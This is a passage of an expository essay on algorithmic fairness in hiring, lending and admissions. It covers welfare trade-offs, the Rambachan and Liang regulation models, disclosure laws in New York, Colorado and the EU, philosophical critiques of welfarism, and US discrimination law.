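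Sometimes requiring parity reduces welfare very little. In the New York bail simulation, requiring equal release rates barely changed the gain from using the algorithm. In such a case, a planner has little reason to resist parity, even if she sees no value in it herself.

### Tracing the trade-off before choosing

Because the welfare loss from imposing a parity criterion varies so much, researchers have developed ways to calculate it before anyone adopts a rule. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) consider three parties. The decision maker, such as a bank, wants profit. The people it decides about gain or lose depending on the decision and on what happens afterwards. A social planner judges how those gains and losses fall across groups, either by the size of the gap between groups or by how well the worst-off group does.

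They first train a model to predict the outcome and then leave it unchanged. They apply many decision rules to its predictions, some with one cut-off for everybody and others with a separate cut-off for each group. They calculate the decision maker's utility and the planner's utility under each rule, and discard a rule if another does better on one and at least as well on the other. The remaining rules form a curve called a Pareto front, which shows how much of one goal the parties must give up to get more of the other. The parties choose a point on the curve only after it is complete.

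Gupta and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets, for credit and hiring, and three real ones, two on loans and one on hospital patients with sepsis. On German loan data, they first found the rules that gave the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity. Many of those rules scored worse for their effects on the bank and the applicants than rules chosen directly for those effects. With some settings, their method leads to the same rules as parity criteria, so they don't regard the criteria as flawed. They object that a parity criterion covers only part of the path from a prediction to its consequences.

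In the German data, how much utility the bank lost depended heavily on what the planner meant by fairness. With separate cut-offs, a planner concerned with the worst-off group could reach a good result while the bank kept about 98% of its maximum utility. A planner who wanted no gap between the groups had to push the bank below 75% of that maximum. A regulator who required equality without first seeing these figures might give up far more utility than it expected.

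They also tried replacing strict cut-offs with lotteries, in which a person's chance of approval rises gradually with the predicted chance of repayment. Lotteries helped most when the planner wanted to close the gap. On new German data with separate rules for each group, lotteries raised the curve's coverage of the possible trade-offs from 63% to 96%. They made almost no difference for the planner concerned with the worst-off group, because a strict cut-off was already close to the best she could do.

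The curve depends on the utilities people enter. Gupta and colleagues chose theirs to represent plausible preferences, and they recommend consulting the people affected and testing other values. The curve can also include rules that leave both groups worse off than they need to be, so a planner who looks only at the gap between groups may choose one of these, a problem called levelling down. To avoid this, the parties need to see how well each group does under every rule as well as the gap.

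## Regulating decision makers who do not share the welfare function

A planner who has settled on weights and cut-offs still has to get other people to use them. Employers, lenders and insurers make many screening decisions for their own purposes, and some would rather not deal with one of the groups. Rambachan and colleagues call this the second-best problem, because the planner can only set rules for the firms that choose who gets a place. They conclude that a regulator who can see everything about a firm's algorithm should let the firm use any characteristic that predicts success, and that discrimination would then disappear. Their conclusion depends on strong assumptions, and most disclosure laws passed so far require firms to reveal much less.

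### What the regulator doesn't know

In the model, many firms each select people for a limited number of places. A firm adds up the expected outcomes of the people it selects, as the planner does, but uses its own weights:

U = Σ λ(g) × θ(w) × t(g, w) × P(g, w)

Here λ(g) is the firm's weight on group g. The other terms mean the same as in the welfare function, except that θ now depends only on a person's characteristics, w, because the model assumes that people with the same characteristics have the same expected outcome regardless of group.

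A non-discriminating firm gives both groups a weight of 1, while a discriminating firm gives the disadvantaged group a lower weight. The discriminating firm therefore sometimes turns down a better worker from that group for a worse one from the other. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, following Gary Becker's 1957 account of employers who give up profit to avoid hiring certain people.

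The regulator also gives both groups a weight of 1, so it wants every firm to behave like a non-discriminating one. But it doesn't know which firms discriminate, or which characteristics predict productivity in each firm's jobs. It can only list the characteristics that firms may use, and can't tell a firm how many people to hire from each group.

### The flexibility trade-off

The running example must change here because each chance of success in it belongs to only one group. Suppose instead that every firm has 50 jobs and 100 applicants, still 50 from each group. The firm knows each applicant's test score and whether they live in the north or south of the city. High scores are more common in group A, and 90% of group A live in the north while 90% of group B live in the south.

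Success in an office job depends only on the score. High scorers have a 0.8 chance of success and low scorers have a 0.6 chance. A non-discriminating office firm hires the 50 high scorers, 30 from group A and 20 from group B, and expects 40 successes.

Now take an office firm that counts a success in group B as half a success. If it can use group membership, it hires all of group A and nobody from group B. If the regulator bans group membership, the firm can still use the other characteristics to guess who belongs to group B. It values an applicant with characteristics w at

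θ(w) × [share of A among people with w + 0.5 × share of B among people with w]

| Score and address | Group A | Group B | Chance of success in an office job | Value to the discriminating firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, north | 27 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Low, north | 18 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| High, south | 3 | 18 | 0.8 | 0.46 |
| Low, south | 2 | 27 | 0.6 | 0.32 |

The firm hires everyone in the north, 45 people from group A and 5 from group B. Expected successes fall from 40 to 35.8. Where someone lives does not predict how well they will do in an office, but it is a good predictor of their group.

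The regulator could ban addresses too. The discriminating firm would then see only the score and value high scorers at 0.64 and low scorers at 0.42, so it would hire the same people as other firms. But suppose some firms have on-call jobs near the north of the city, and only address affects success in these jobs. Northerners have a 0.8 chance of success and southerners 0.6. If an on-call firm can't use addresses, its expected successes also fall from 40 to 35.8, whether or not it discriminates.

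Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility trade-off. Each extra characteristic lets some firms predict better and gives discriminating firms another way to screen people out. They prove that the regulator's problem is to minimise

loss from poorer prediction + share of firms that discriminate × extra loss from screening

The table applies this to 100 firms, 20% of which discriminate whichever kind of job they offer.

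| On-call firms | Successes lost if the regulator bans addresses | Successes lost if it permits them | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 76 | Ban |
| 20 | 84 | 67 | Permit |

When 20 firms have on-call jobs, the regulator does best by letting employers hire by address, even though it knows that 16 discriminating office firms will use addresses to keep out group B. It can't identify those firms by looking for employers who hire by address, because the honest on-call firms do so too.

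### Why the best rules resemble discrimination law

The regulator never loses anything by banning the use of group membership in predictions. In this model, a person's group adds nothing to a prediction once the firm knows their other characteristics, so only a discriminating firm has a reason to use it. The ban matches the existing prohibition on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group.

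For other characteristics, the regulator in Rambachan and colleagues' slides has to judge whether the characteristic predicts the outcome well enough across the market to make up for how well it predicts group membership. Courts ask something similar in disparate impact cases, where an employer uses a rule that doesn't mention a group but disproportionately harms it. An employer who can't show that the rule has much to do with the job is likely to lose.

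Even the simple ban is hard to enforce when people make the decisions. In the model, the regulator can see each firm's decision rule, but a hiring manager's rule exists only in the manager's head. The regulator has to infer it from a limited number of hires, by checking whether people with the same characteristics fare equally well in both groups. With 20 yes-or-no characteristics there are more than a million combinations, and most firms will never see two applicants with the same combination. Rambachan and colleagues cite a result that the number of decisions needed for a reliable test can grow exponentially with the number of characteristics.

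### The résumé experiment and the audit of an algorithm

Mullainathan knew this difficulty from one of his earliest projects. He and the economist Marianne Bertrand sent thousands of résumés to American employers, randomly giving half of them white-sounding names such as Brendan Miller and half Black-sounding names such as Jamal Jones. Employers therefore had no reason besides the names to prefer one half. In his 2019 lecture, he gave callback rates of about 8.5% for the white-sounding names and 6.2% for the Black-sounding ones, a relative gap of 37%. For stronger résumés, the rates were 10.7% and 6.7%, a gap of 60%.

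Mullainathan called the experiment's result an indirect statistical guess about discrimination in the world. He couldn't rely on managers to tell him what they would have done with a different name on the résumé, and he had no way to correct them once he found the problem.

Mullainathan compared this with his audit of the care-management algorithm. An auditor who has an algorithm can change one input and see immediately whether the output changes. The developer can also correct a mistake everywhere at once. He therefore proposed that "regulation should force storage of all inputs." When an audience member asked about systems that engineers retrain constantly, he conceded that storage could become expensive for a system like Google's search engine, but he pointed out that the objective stays fixed even when the data change.

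An auditor can change the name on a résumé to test whether an algorithm uses names. This test wouldn't catch the discriminating office firm, whose algorithm ignores both name and group. Changing the address would change that firm's decision, but it would also change the decision at an honest on-call firm. To tell these firms apart, the auditor has to know whether address predicts success in the job.

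### What full disclosure changes

Rambachan and colleagues prove that if firms disclose only their decision rules, the regulator faces the same trade-off as before. It can see that a firm hires by address but not why. They note in their slides that disclosure still helps in practice, because the regulator no longer has to guess the rule from past hires and can enforce whatever bans it has chosen.

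In an algorithmic audit, the firm also hands over its training data and training procedure, so the regulator can check for itself which characteristics predict success. The regulator can then write a different list of permitted characteristics for each kind of job. Office firms may use scores but not addresses, on-call firms may use addresses but not scores, and no firm may use group membership. Under these rules, every firm in the example gets 40 expected successes.

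The model measures discrimination as the share of discriminating firms that decide differently from a non-discriminating firm in the same position. When the regulator lets every firm use addresses, this share is 80%, because 16 of the 20 discriminating firms have office jobs. With audits, it is zero, because the discriminating firms still dislike group B but can no longer act on that dislike.

This works only if the characteristics that predict poor outcomes are more common in the disadvantaged group. High scorers in the example are more productive and more likely to belong to group A, so a discriminating firm wants them for both reasons. Suppose the job instead requires a second language spoken mostly by people in group B. A firm that dislikes group B might ignore language skills and hire worse workers, and the regulator can't prevent this by permitting the firm to consider those skills.

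The same condition creates a problem for the claim that audits always reduce discrimination. Rambachan and colleagues prove that some discrimination survives without audits if discriminating firms would rank some people in the wrong order even when they could use only the relevant characteristics. But the condition about poor outcomes rules that out, so their proofs about regulation with and without audits don't apply to the same markets. In the example with 10 on-call firms, the regulator ends discrimination by banning addresses, so audits would help only by letting the on-call firms hire better workers. With 20 on-call firms, audits end discrimination that would otherwise continue.

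### What the result assumes

Banning the use of group membership doesn't reduce accuracy in the regulation model because the model assumes that groups don't differ once the firm knows people's characteristics. This excludes cases like the college admissions test, where hiding race made predictions worse, so the model can't be used to judge whether a ban would be worth the loss of accuracy.

Rambachan and colleagues assume that the regulator has no equity aim beyond ending discrimination, and they describe this assumption as strong too. In the example, an audited on-call firm hires 45 people from group A and 5 from group B, which is a complete success under the model. A planner who gave group B a higher weight would disagree, and would need tools that the model leaves out, such as hiring subsidies or better transport from the south.

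The characteristics must not reveal group membership perfectly. If they did, a discriminating firm could reproduce any group-based rule without mentioning group, and the regulator might have to ban even characteristics that predict success. Firms and society must also agree on the outcome of interest. A regulator who applied the model to the care-management algorithm but accepted cost as the outcome would have approved every characteristic that predicted cost, and Black patients would have been no better off. The regulator would at least have learned from the audit which outcome the company had chosen.

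Firms in the model can't tamper with an audit's findings, which are the truth rather than an estimate. Real firms have limited data, in which an irrelevant characteristic can look useful by chance. A firm that wanted to justify using addresses could try several measures of performance until it found one that addresses predict, such as punctuality. The model also leaves out employers who discriminate because of mistaken stereotypes rather than dislike.

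Finally, every firm in the audited market uses an algorithm. Mullainathan remarked that if he wanted to discriminate and the law made him store everything, he would start by not using an algorithm. Disclosure rules that apply only to algorithms give the worst employers a reason to keep relying on managers. He saw a version of this risk in Amazon's decision to drop its recruitment tool. Amazon still had the human hiring process that the tool had learned from, though many people considered the decision a victory.

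### When to withhold information from an algorithm's designer

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study a decision maker who doesn't want to discriminate but doesn't care about equality either. A hospital, for example, may want as many correct diagnoses as possible, while a policymaker also wants similar error rates in two groups. The policymaker controls only the information that the hospital's algorithm receives. It can ban an input, make it less precise or add random noise to it. Berkeley administrators did something similar in 1997, when they gave the law school's admissions committee test scores in bands instead of exact numbers.

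The researchers describe each possible result by the error rates for the two groups. One result is clearly better than another if it improves on at least one of three measures (the two error rates and the gap between them) and is no worse on the others. They call the set of results that no other result clearly beats the fairness-accuracy frontier.

In one of their examples, half of each group needs treatment. Without a test, the hospital has to guess and is wrong for half the patients in each group. The test lowers the error rate to 0% for the red group and 40% for the blue group. A policymaker who cares only about the gap in error rates will withhold the test, although it would help both groups. This is levelling down again, and a planner who maximizes a weighted sum of benefits would never do it.

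Even that policymaker would change its mind if it could treat the groups' data differently. It could pass on the blue group's results unchanged and add noise to the red group's results until they were also right only 60% of the time. Both groups would then have an error rate of 40%, which is better than 50%. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a policymaker who can use group identity should never completely ban another input that would change some decisions in each group.

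Whether to ban group identity as an input depends on the algorithm's other inputs. Liang and colleagues call inputs group-balanced if each group has the lower error rate under the algorithm that is best for it. If the inputs are strictly group-balanced, banning group identity makes every policymaker in their model worse off. If one group has the lower error rate even under the algorithm that is best for the other group, some policymakers lose nothing from the ban.

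This is compatible with the advice of Rambachan and colleagues, who want the regulator to ban the use of group membership. They assume that group membership adds nothing to the other characteristics, in which case the inputs can't be strictly balanced and the result about bans doesn't apply. The two pieces of advice conflict when the same record means different things in different groups. A firm that wants accuracy could then use group identity to make better decisions about everyone, while a discriminating firm could use it to exclude people. Neither model covers the case where the regulator can't tell which kind of firm it is dealing with.

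The hospital model also sets no limit on how many patients can be treated. A planner who wants the lowest weighted sum of errors can therefore reveal all the information, and a hospital that aims for accuracy will make the best decision for each patient. But a firm with only 50 places to fill and different weights from the planner's would use the same information to choose different people.

Liang and colleagues tested their ideas on the care-management data, using an algorithm to predict which patients would be among the sickest few percent. Even the version that was most accurate for Black patients was wrong about 4.2% of them, compared with 1.9% of white patients. A policymaker who wanted to close that gap might therefore have to accept more mistakes about both groups. These error rates give equal weight to missed sick patients and false alarms. Predicting that nobody was very sick would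 have helped no one, yet it would have been wrong for only 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients.

### Disclosure laws in 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated hiring tools. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. An employer who uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it each year and publish a summary of the audit. The main figures are the rates at which the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity.

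In the example, the discriminating office firm and the honest on-call firm both hire 90% of group A and 10% of group B, so their published audits would look identical. To tell the firms apart, the model's regulator needs to know whether address predicts success in each job, which the auditor doesn't have to establish.

Compliance also appears to have been poor. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers decide whether their tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

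The agency has since become more active. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division for complex investigations. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and pricing models now. With more staff, the agency can find more employers who haven't published an audit, but this won't change which figures the audits contain.

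Colorado has no such duties in force yet. Its 2024 AI law never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, housing, education, health care and public benefits.

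Under Colorado's new law, most of the information goes to businesses and consumers. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, developers must tell the firms that use their systems about intended uses, known limitations and the categories of training data. Knowing these categories wouldn't let anyone retrain the algorithm or test whether a characteristic predicts success.

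ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that people who receive an unfavourable decision must be given, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the algorithm's part in it, and a way to ask what personal data the algorithm used. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that lenders will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct errors. This would help someone whose recorded address was wrong, but not someone whose address was accurate yet irrelevant, because that person can't see how other borrowers from the same area repaid.

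The law that Colorado abandoned would have given the regulator more information. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, developers would have had to summarise their training data for the firms using their systems and report known risks of discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. The replacement requires developers and users to keep records showing their compliance for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

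Nobody can measure compliance before the law takes effect, and enforcement may be light at first. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, quotes the attorney general's department as saying that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and complains that the department hasn't defined the phrase. Intentional violations may also be hard to prove. The model's office firm discriminates intentionally when it hires by address, but an investigator would need the firm's training data to show that it had no better reason.

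The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to the model's audit. It classifies many systems for hiring, credit scoring and life or health insurance as high-risk, and requires their developers to give the authorities access to documentation and training data. The authorities can also demand source code if they can't check a system any other way. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

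Even with full access to a developer's files, the authorities may not see everything that the regulator described by Rambachan and colleagues sees. A developer often sells the same scoring system to many employers, and each employer sets its own cut-offs and may combine the score with a manager's opinion. The training data would show whether address predicts success among the workers in those data, but the authorities would also have to inspect an employer to find out how it uses the score.

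## Checking the result against rights, desert and discrimination law

A firm could follow the planner's cut-offs exactly, give a regulator all its files, and still wrong some of the people it rejects. In the running example, a weight of 1.5 on group B gives a cut-off of 0.8 for group A and about 0.53 for group B. Suppose one more applicant from each group has a 0.7 chance of success. The planner admits the applicant from group B and rejects the one from group A solely because of their groups. A different weight might treat these two alike, but any rule with two cut-offs can treat equally promising people differently.

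The complaint is that the planner judges rules only by their results. Better data wouldn't resolve it, because she has made no mistake about either applicant.

### What welfarism leaves out

Philosophers call the planner's approach consequentialism, which Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, summarize as the view that only outcomes matter. Welfarism is a narrower form of consequentialism. The economist Amartya Sen defined it in 1979, in a passage that Chang (2000) quotes in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, as the view that the goodness of a situation depends only on how well off the people in it are. Welfarism therefore rules out treating a violated right as bad in itself, which other forms of consequentialism can allow.

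Suppose group B is poorer than group A by the same amount in two towns. In one town, a drought ruined group B's farms. In the other, officials seized the farms and gave them to group A. If well-being is distributed the same way in both towns today, a welfare function that depends only on well-being must lead to the same admissions in both. Many people would say group B has a stronger claim in the second town. A planner can give group B a higher weight there, but her reason comes from a theory of compensation that isn't part of the welfare function.

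Welfarism also counts satisfactions that many people think should count for nothing. If some students in group A dislike having classmates from group B, their displeasure is a loss of well-being, and a strict welfarist would subtract it from the value of admitting group B. Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) considers ways to filter out such preferences, such as counting only what people want for their own lives. The welfare function in the running example avoids the problem by counting successes instead of feelings. But a planner who counts only successes has decided that some kinds of well-being are irrelevant, so she isn't a strict welfarist either.

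Card and Smith think the parity criteria do worse by the same standard. The criteria cover only the people being judged, leave out everything after the immediate decision, and make one statistic the only thing that matters. Mullainathan's approach can avoid all three faults, although the 2020 welfare function, as written, also covers only applicants.

### Claims that a larger total doesn't answer

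In the earlier payoff table for pretrial release, jail was the better choice whenever the risk of a crime was above 20%. Under that rule, a defendant with a 21% risk goes to jail, although no court has convicted him and about four in five people like him would commit no crime if released. He may object that the judge owes him a fair hearing about his own conduct, and that benefits to strangers don't make up for denying him one.

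The planner's table counts this defendant's lost job and freedom, but he objects to letting other people's gains outweigh them. Coleman (2003), in *The Grounds of Welfare*, describes this as a classic objection to utilitarianism, which can sacrifice one person for the good of many. Some economists defend changes that create losers on the grounds that the winners gain enough that they could compensate them. Coleman replies that the losers don't actually get the compensation. He compares this to his being potentially President of the United States, which has no bearing on how anyone should treat him now.

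Someone who thinks that all suitable applicants have an equal claim to a place may prefer a lottery. Card and Smith describe a rule that sets a minimum standard and gives everyone who meets it the same chance, and cite the American diversity visa lottery as an example. If the minimum in the running example is a 0.55 chance of success, 70 people qualify for the 50 places, and expected successes fall from 38 to 35.4. A planner who counts only successes sees no benefit to offset this loss of 2.6, while a supporter of the lottery thinks the loss is reasonable because the 70 people are treated as equals.

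### Merit and where it comes from

An applicant from group A with a 0.7 chance of success may feel that he has earned a place ahead of someone with a 0.55 chance. The planner uses these chances only to forecast what a place will produce. She treats an applicant who reached 0.7 through years of evening study the same as one who got there with expensive tutoring, even though someone who thinks people should get what they deserve would see a difference between them.

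The philosopher Derek Leben (2020) includes desert among five considerations that can justify different fairness metrics for the same risk-assessment tool. The others are intentions, compensation, consent and consequences. If he is right, people who disagree about a metric may be disagreeing about a moral principle, which more statistics won't settle.

It is hard to say how much of a person's merit is their own doing. In the lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2021) warns that models of fairness usually take merit as given. He describes a 1983 model in which two groups start with equal ability, but employers find it harder to judge one group's ability from schooling. Members of that group gain less from studying, so they study less and become less productive. An employer who then hires the most productive workers rewards a real difference in productivity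 that employers helped to create.

Ben Eidelson, a law professor at Harvard, argues in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020) that some concerns about algorithms grow stronger as predictions become more accurate. If merit is unjustly distributed, an algorithm that identifies it accurately can still be troubling. Goldsmith-Pinkham's slides include a possible example, a study in which he and three colleagues used 9.4 million American mortgages to compare a standard statistical model of default with a more accurate machine learning model. In a simulated competitive market, the more accurate model raised the share of Black applicants who got a loan from 77.7% to 79.3%. It also raised their average interest rate from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points above the market average, while the average rate for white non-Hispanic borrowers fell slightly.

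A planner could respond by giving Black borrowers' gains more weight. Someone who cares about desert has a harder problem, because they must decide how much of their credit record each borrower deserves.

### Kasy's two paradigms

Kasy thinks merit often serves as an excuse. He imagines a company that promotes whoever an algorithm predicts will add most to profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, because it predicts that Lakisha will have children and that Jamal will have to care for older relatives. An economist examines the system and finds no bias, since it maximises profit as intended. Kasy also imagines a university that uses different cut-offs for different groups to admit more minority students. John, a white applicant, complains, and an auditor finds that the algorithm discriminated against him because it didn't treat applicants with the same predicted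 grades alike.

Both verdicts belong to what Kasy calls the fairness paradigm. Under it, an analyst accepts the decision maker's goal as legitimate, defines merit as a person's contribution to that goal, and allows unequal treatment that reflects differences in merit. Under the welfare paradigm, which Kasy prefers, the analyst asks how each decision affects people's lives and usually gives more weight to those who are worse off. The promotions then look worse and the university's cut-offs look better.

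Kasy's charge that most definitions of fairness encode the decision maker's interests follows from this account of merit. Equal opportunity, for example, compares people who would succeed, and in a hiring algorithm "success" usually means being worth the wage. He also proves that a firm whose profits are close to the highest possible must come close to meeting several of the criteria. The gap between two groups in the share of productive applicants hired can be no larger than

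[R / min(w, 1 − w)] × (1 / P₁ + 1 / P₀)

Here a productive worker adds 1 to profits and an unproductive one adds 0. The wage is w, and R is the profit per applicant that the firm loses by not knowing who is productive. P₁ and P₀ are the shares of all applicants who are both productive and in group 1 or group 0, respectively. If w is 0.5, R is 0.01 and both shares are 0.25, the gap is at most 16 percentage points. The gap falls to zero as R falls to zero.

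Kasy's charge is most justified when prediction is nearly perfect. When prediction is less accurate, a fairness criterion can restrain the decision maker. In the running example, equal opportunity rules out the plan with the most successes. Kasy exempts demographic parity, which doesn't mention merit. His charge also applies less well to a hospital that defines merit as medical need, because the hospital's goal is then close to the patient's interest. The charge is still a good reason to ask whose goal a criterion takes for granted.

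### Whether fairness can make everyone worse off

In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), the best-known defence of welfarism, Kaplow and Shavell argue that anyone who gives weight to something besides well-being must sometimes prefer a policy that is worse for everyone.

Their argument works like this. Suppose a college could offer rejected applicants a hearing that never changes the decision, and nobody cares whether they get one. Everyone is equally well off with or without the hearing, but someone who values due process for its own sake still prefers the policy that includes it. Now suppose the hearing costs everybody a penny. If the value this person places on due process outweighs the penny, they will still prefer the hearing, although it makes everyone worse off. If applicants do care about being heard, the hearing adds to their well-being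 and a welfarist can count it.

The argument doesn't count against group weights. According to Chang, Kaplow and Shavell allow a welfarist to favour people because of who they are, even to "give more to Joe because he is tall". The argument does apply to the 2018 function if the college values diversity for its own sake, since the college would then be willing to make everyone slightly worse off in return for a more diverse class.

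Critics have attacked the argument's assumptions. Chang proposes that fairness should decide unless everyone prefers another option, in which case society should choose that option. People would have a right to fair treatment that they could waive, and such a rule can never make everyone worse off. He takes an example from Sen, in which a prude and a lewd man each have a right to decide whether to read a scandalous book. Left alone, the lewd man reads it and the prude doesn't. But both would prefer that only the prude read it, the prude to protect the lewd man's morals and the lewd man for amusement. Chang's rule lets them agree to that.

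Kaplow and Shavell object that under this rule the smallest saving can outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone agrees to give up their right. Kaplow and Shavell also object that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is possible, as when the prude agrees to read the book only because the lewd man would otherwise read it. Chang thinks this is natural for rights that people can bargain with. He concedes that fairness doesn't count when nobody wants it, but he expects his rule to lead to almost the same choices in practice as an ordinary theory of fairness, because finding out what everyone prefers takes considerable effort.

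Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment on the 2001 paper, accept its result for a single society. They point out that, without further assumptions, two societies can still use different welfare functions for reasons unrelated to well-being. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree in their reply but consider the point irrelevant, because the principles they oppose, such as making the punishment fit the crime, apply within one society. The point does matter for Mullainathan's planner, because in the example of the two towns she can give group B a higher weight in the town where officials took its land.

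Coleman rejects the argument at an earlier stage, because a loss of welfare is a decisive objection to fairness only if welfare is all that matters, and that is what Kaplow and Shavell need to prove. He thinks any good explanation of why welfare is valuable will show that fairness is valuable too. But he calls their detailed study of how legal rules affect welfare nearly invaluable, so someone who rejects welfarism can still find the planner's calculations useful.

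The argument is also weaker in admissions than it looks. When places are scarce, every plan that fills them is better for some applicants than for others. The rejected applicant from group A wants the place himself, not a policy that would hurt everyone.

### Rights as limits on the planner

A planner who accepts that people have rights can maximise welfare among the rules that respect those rights. Card and Smith describe theories of duty as limits on the policies a decision maker may consider. Suppose everyone in the running example has a right to face the same cut-off. The planner who gives group B a weight of 1.5 then has to choose the plan with 30 and 20 places, which scores 45 instead of 46.25 by her own measure. She can still choose the outcome, count the effects on people she rejects and improve the predictions.

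Anyone who adds rights accepts that welfare isn't the only standard, and brings back constraints imposed in advance, which Mullainathan and his co-authors wanted to replace. But unlike a parity criterion, a right belongs to a person. The applicant with a 0.7 chance can say that the planner wronged him by using a higher cut-off. It is harder to say who is wronged when 40% of one group and 60% of another get places.

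Enforcing a right can also harm the people who hold it. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues measured the harm from ignoring race when estimating the risk of diabetes. A race-blind model puts the risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 at 1.15%, below the 1.5% cut-off for testing, but the true rate among Asian patients with that estimate is close to 2%. Overall, under the race-blind model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a worthwhile test and about 9% of white patients would get an unnecessary one. A patient could reasonably want to waive a right to race-blind treatment here, as Chang's rule allows.

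The planner also has to decide which rights people have. Card and Smith note that theories of duty often struggle to justify their particular restrictions. Gabriel (2022) draws on Rawls for a partial answer in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that AI systems increasingly shape society's basic institutions, and that in those settings they must support citizens' rights and meet a standard of public justification. These requirements would cover courts and probably large lenders. His argument leaves open whether citizens have a right to a single cut-off.

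### Counting more kinds of outcome

A planner can also try to include the objections in the welfare function by counting the harms behind them. Jailing people without a proper hearing may make a whole neighbourhood afraid of the courts. Rejecting a stronger applicant because of his group may make him bitter and lead others to doubt the people who got in. Card and Smith apply this approach to a doctor who kills one patient to save five. The killing looks beneficial only if one ignores what would happen once people knew that doctors did such things. They also describe rule consequentialism, which judges a general rule by its results rather than judging each act separately. On this view, a planner might support a firm right to a hearing because officials who can make exceptions will make too many.

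Anyone who gives this reply concedes that the first list of outcomes was too short. The reply also makes rights depend on the facts. If the neighbourhood never found out that hearings were being skipped, the planner would have less reason to hold them, but the defendant would have the same complaint.

She could avoid that result by counting a missing hearing as bad even when it makes nobody worse off. Her function would then no longer be welfarist, and Kaplow and Shavell's argument would apply to it. Kasy lists several things that a measure of individual welfare might include, such as legal rights, resources, opportunities and the lives people actually lead. A planner who includes rights has to decide how much other benefit can make up for losing one, and some people think no amount can.

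### Group cut-offs in American law

American law recognises the complaint of the rejected applicant with a 0.7 chance. Disparate treatment law protects people of every race, and a separate cut-off for each racial group explicitly treats people differently because of race. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids such cut-offs in employment, with narrow exceptions.

Congress has also banned this method specifically. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported scores on an aptitude test as percentiles within each applicant's racial group, so the same answers could earn a Black applicant a higher score than a white one. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it illegal to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The planner can apply the rule by dividing the cut-off by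 a group's weight or by multiplying each member's score by that weight, and the ban covers both. It may also cover a test that uses race to improve its predictions, since race then changes the score. Employers could argue that an algorithm that reads résumés isn't a "test", but that would be risky.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering race in admissions. Colleges may still consider an applicant's account of how race affected their life, as long as they use it to judge that person's character or abilities. American colleges can therefore generally no longer use the separate cut-offs by race that Kleinberg and colleagues recommended in 2018.

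Explicit weights were hard to defend in court even before then. In 2003 the Court struck down a University of Michigan policy that gave minority applicants a fixed bonus of 20 points. On the same day, it upheld a policy at the university's law school that considered race without assigning it a number. Mullainathan sees it as an advantage that algorithms make trade-offs explicit, but for race, this made the trade-off easier to challenge.

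### Federal policy on unintentional discrimination

A firm can also face a claim over a rule that doesn't mention race. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the established test for disparate impact. A worker must show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business purpose, but the worker can still win by proposing a less discriminatory alternative. Under a similar test in health care, predicting illness instead of cost might be such an alternative.

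The federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact claims since 2025. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent. The office said disparate impact should serve only to "smoke out intentional discrimination", as quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026).

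Knappenberger reports that the office wants three changes. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. A worker would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. In the earlier model of regulation, the first change would make it harder to stop the discriminating office firm from hiring by address. The firm could say that hiring workers who live nearby is convenient, even though address doesn't predict success in its jobs.

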